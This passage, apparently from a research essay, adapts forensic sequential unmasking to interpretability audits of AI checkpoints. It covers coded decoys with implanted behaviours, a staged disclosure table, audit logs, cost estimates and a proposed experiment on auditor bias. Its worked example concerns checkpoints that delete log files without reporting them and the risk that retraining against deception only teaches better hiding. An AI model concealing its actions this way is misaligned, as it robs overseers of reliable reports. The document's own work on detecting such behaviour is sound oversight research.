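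Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop the expanded method and its worksheet, criticised the experiment, and Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). One criticism was that participants learned the correct checklist score before giving their final assessment, which real experts don't. The researchers had done this so that everyone would start from the same score, but it also erased any error that irrelevant information had caused in the scoring. The experiment therefore shows that delaying irrelevant information does not necessarily protect the final assessment, but it cannot show whether the delay protects the initial scoring.

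Receiving information late can also improve a final judgement. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026) reviews an experiment in which English investigators decided whether a mock scene showed a domestic homicide or a burglary that had led to a killing. Some wrote down their first explanation after learning who had left certain traces, and others wrote it down before learning this. Those who learned early were right more often at first, but nearly all of those who learned late then changed their explanation to the burglary and ended up right more often. Udo and colleagues suggest that the late group could use the new information to test an explanation of their own, while the early group struggled to absorb everything at once.

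In both experiments, late information still changed the final judgement, which is good only if the information is relevant. The gunshot study by Dror and colleagues fits this pattern, and they suggest that order matters little when the physical evidence is very weak or very clear.

Some laboratories have acted without waiting for better evidence. Krane and colleagues wrote that some crime laboratories were already using sequential unmasking, and *Science serving justice* reports that another group of forensic scientists had put a risk-based tool into practice, with measures such as removing irrelevant case information. The biologist Jeffrey Wells had objected in 2009 that nobody knew how common the bias was, so nobody could tell whether the remedy had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, added that several of the supporting studies had tested students, and that a remedy could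 cause new problems. Krane and colleagues replied that sequential unmasking cost virtually nothing. That is a good reason to adopt it in a laboratory that only has to reorder its steps, but it doesn't answer Wells, because adoption alone doesn't show how much the method helps.

Researchers also disagree about whether sequential unmasking is a form of blinding. Oberlader and Verschuere treat blinding as the inspiration for the expanded method, and tested what happens when irrelevant information arrives late. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride object that examiners should never receive irrelevant information. In the 2015 letter, Dror and colleagues likewise distinguished sequential unmasking from tools that prevent exposure, since it eventually shows examiners the biasing information they need. Sequential unmasking starts with a blind judgement and ends with an unblinded one, so a reader needs to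 know which one a report contains.

### Doubts from crime scenes and autopsies

Unlike fingerprint examiners, who receive a print and a question, crime-scene investigators have to decide where to look. Udo and colleagues found that investigators often search by imagining what the offender might have done, and that background information can help them do so. They doubt that investigators could document their first impressions before learning potentially biasing information. They add that the expanded method doesn't explain how investigators should use information once they have it, and that nobody has tested the method on investigators.

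They describe an alternative that Dutch researchers are developing, in which investigators write down several possible scenarios and work out which traces each one predicts. For example, blood on a broken window might suggest that the burglar was cut while breaking in, so investigators might search the bathroom, where the burglar could have treated the wound. Studies so far have had mixed results on whether considering alternatives reduces bias.

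Blinding can do serious harm when it withholds a fact the examiner needs. To avoid bias, the pathologist who examined George Floyd declined to watch the video of his death before the autopsy. In their *Letter to the Editor* (2021), Michael Freeman and Ellen Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation and that nobody should hide them. To check for bias, they instead propose swapping the identities of the people involved, keeping the other facts of the case the same, and asking whether the conclusion would change.

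### A staged audit

The following procedure adapts these forensic methods and does not describe any developer's existing practice. An audit manager, who knows everything about the models but does no interpretation, gives the auditors checkpoints under random codes. The checkpoints include the release candidate, other real checkpoints, and decoys with and without an implanted behaviour. The auditors spend the same amount of time on each, and they know from the start what access the deployed model will have.

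The table gives the order in which they learn the rest. The last column shows Quigley-McBride and colleagues' ratings for the nearest forensic parallel.

| Stage | What auditors learn | Nearest forensic parallel | Biasing power / irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coded checkpoints and their activations | Crime-scene sample | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | The base model from which the developer trained the checkpoints | Suspect's sample | 4 / 1 |
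| 3 | The interventions and their training data | Results of similar past cases | 4 / 3 |
| 4 | The developer's view of whether the interventions worked | Another examiner's decision | 4 / 5 |
| 5, or never | Release status | Knowing that a person's case depends on the result | 5 / 5 |

The parallels are loose, but they lead to a sensible order for the stages. Auditors get the base model early because comparing versions is very useful, and they get the developer's opinion after the facts it is based on.

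In stage 1, auditors record how they interpret each signal, how confident they are, and what result would change their minds, much as DNA analysts write down in advance which alleles would exclude a person. After each later stage, they may add to these entries but not delete them. If an auditor changes an entry they were confident in, a second auditor who has not been told the training history must review the change.

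The log records every revision with the time, the reason, what the auditor had just learned, and any new test. A new test provides evidence about the model, while a revision without one shows how the history alone changed the auditor's opinion. Auditors can also use Freeman and Strömmer's check by asking whether they would interpret the signal the same way if two checkpoints swapped histories.

### The two checkpoints under this procedure

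In the earlier example, checkpoints A and B show the same weak "concealment" signal while deleting a log file without reporting it. Only B, the release candidate, has been retrained against deception. In the staged audit, auditors receive the two checkpoints as K4 and K9, mixed in with two clean decoys and two decoys trained to conceal things.

In stage 1, the auditor checks whether the feature also responds to deletions that the models openly report. Suppose it is active in about 90 of 100 such deletions in K4, K9 and the clean decoys, and is much stronger when the other decoys hide something. The auditor writes that the weak signal mostly follows file deletion, and judges it 1.5 times as likely in a model that conceals as in one that does not. The auditor makes the same entry for K4 and K9 because the evidence for both is the same.

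In stage 2, the auditor learns that researchers built the feature dictionary on the base model, tests it, and finds that it fits K9 less well than K4. The auditor logs lower confidence in the label for K9 and cites this test. In stage 3, the auditor learns about K9's retraining and logs the two explanations it raises, a residue and better hiding. The auditor also checks whether the retraining acted on the feature itself. If it did, the ratio would move towards 1. Suppose it did not, and the auditor keeps the ratio of 1.5.

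The manager can now combine the reading with what the developer knows about training. With a prior of 10 per cent, K4 has a 14 per cent chance of concealing. If retraining halved the prior for K9 to 5 per cent, its chance is 7 per cent. An auditor who knew about the retraining might have reported that 7 per cent directly, and a manager who then counted the retraining again would get less than 4 per cent. The log prevents this double counting because it records the reading's likelihood ratio of 1.5 separately from the training history.

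In stage 5, the auditor may learn that K9 is about to be released to users. The auditor may then be tempted to soften or sharpen the entry for K9, but would have no new evidence about the model to justify the change. The manager can prevent this temptation by never revealing the release status.

### What it would cost

Sequential unmasking would take far more time and skilled staff in an audit than in a DNA laboratory. The human auditors in the sandbagging game had 32 hours per model in their first phase. At that rate, K4 and K9 take 64 hours, and the four decoys add 128. The manager and the reviewing auditor must be skilled enough to audit models themselves, so a small team may not be able to spare them. A company that has only a day or two before staff start using a model could not run all five stages.

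Two clean decoys are also too few to estimate error rates well. Even if the auditors correctly clear both, their true false-positive rate could be as high as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. They would have to clear 14 without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 20 per cent, so a developer would need to pool results from many audits. Auditors may also recognise the implanted decoys, since narrow training leaves readable traces. And if decoys make auditors more conservative, as line-ups make examiners, the auditors will miss more real problems.

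Auditors without the history may also miss leads. If they don't know that an earlier checkpoint hid its deletions, they may never test for that behavior. Informed auditors can miss things too, because they look for what they expect. Udo and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Unlike a crime scene, which nobody can fully restore after a search, a saved checkpoint stays the same. Auditors can therefore go back to it once they know the history, but only if the plan leaves them enough hours after stage 3.

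Blind re-examination takes less staff time. Informed auditors would search freely, then give a colleague who doesn't know the history coded excerpts from several checkpoints, including a random sample of apparently clean results. At half an hour each, 20 excerpts would take ten hours. This can't find a problem that nobody searched for, but it tests the interpretations that a release decision depends on, and it is probably the best use of scarce staff shortly before a launch.

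### What an audit report should disclose

Whichever procedure they use, auditors can record what they knew on an audit card. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed these cards in *Audit Cards* (2025). They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each part of the card. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the auditors' access and resources, and 13 gave no such information. They averaged 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors were chosen and paid, and 17 gave no information on it. Companies may have improved since then, and the scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

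An entry on the auditors' knowledge of a model's training would state:

- what the auditors knew about each checkpoint's interventions and release status, and when they learned it;
- their readings before and after each disclosure, with the number and direction of the revisions;
- how many clean decoys they flagged and how many implanted behaviours they found;
- what they guessed about each checkpoint's history at the end.

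A developer can redact the details of an intervention and still say that the auditors knew about it from the first day, so commercial secrecy is not a good reason to leave that out.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on human interpretability auditors could give them identical evidence and vary only the training history they are told. Each auditor would receive several packets, each containing part of a transcript, some labelled features, a few verbal descriptions of activations and the result of a steering test from one checkpoint. Some packets would come from clean models and others from models with an implanted behaviour, including some where retraining had removed the behaviour and some where it had failed.

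The organisers would randomly attach a true history, a false history or no history to each packet. A false history contains no information about the model, so any difference between the false-history and no-history groups is contextual bias. Comparing the true-history and no-history groups would show whether auditors gain more from real information than they lose to bias. Some false histories should be reassuring and others alarming. Auditors would report whether they saw a problem and how probable it was, and the organisers would calculate discrimination and the decision threshold for each group.

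For a test at the 5 per cent significance level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent readings needed in each group is about:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average.

| Difference to detect | Readings per group |
|---|---|
| False positives rise from 20% to 35% | 138 |
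| Problems caught fall from 80% to 50%, as in the earlier example of a stricter auditor | 39 |
| Problems caught fall from 82.3% to 75.5%, as when people comparing faces heard "no match" | about 560 |

Full audits are not feasible at this scale. At the sandbagging game's 32 hours per model, two groups of 138 would take about 8,800 person-hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Packets that take half an hour would reduce this to 138 hours for two groups, or 207 for all three. Auditors would also need packets from flawed models, because clean models have no flaws to miss.

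Readings by the same person are not independent, since some auditors are more suspicious than others. If each auditor read ten packets from one group and the correlation between one person's readings were 0.1, the experiment would need 1.9 times as many readings. That means 27 auditors per group, or 81 in all, and there may not be that many people with the skills and the time. Using students instead would be open to Ostrum's objection. The organisers could vary the history from packet to packet and compare readings by the same auditor. This needs fewer people but makes it easier for auditors to guess the experiment's purpose.

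A model audit could borrow two more ideas from Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment. They registered a stopping rule in advance, with a minimum of 200 participants and a maximum of 400, and planned to stop once the evidence was clear either way. They also had a group that received the irrelevant information late. Similarly, a fourth group of auditors could record a reading, then receive a false history and revise. Participants in the reoffending experiment learned the right answer before revising, but these auditors should not, so that the experiment measures both their first reading and how far the history moves it.

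Short packets can't show whether knowing a model's training history changes where auditors search. Testing that would require long audits and different measures, such as which tests the auditors run and how many hours they spend on each suspicion. Language-model agents could run many of these audits, which would help in designing a smaller study of human auditors but could not replace that study.
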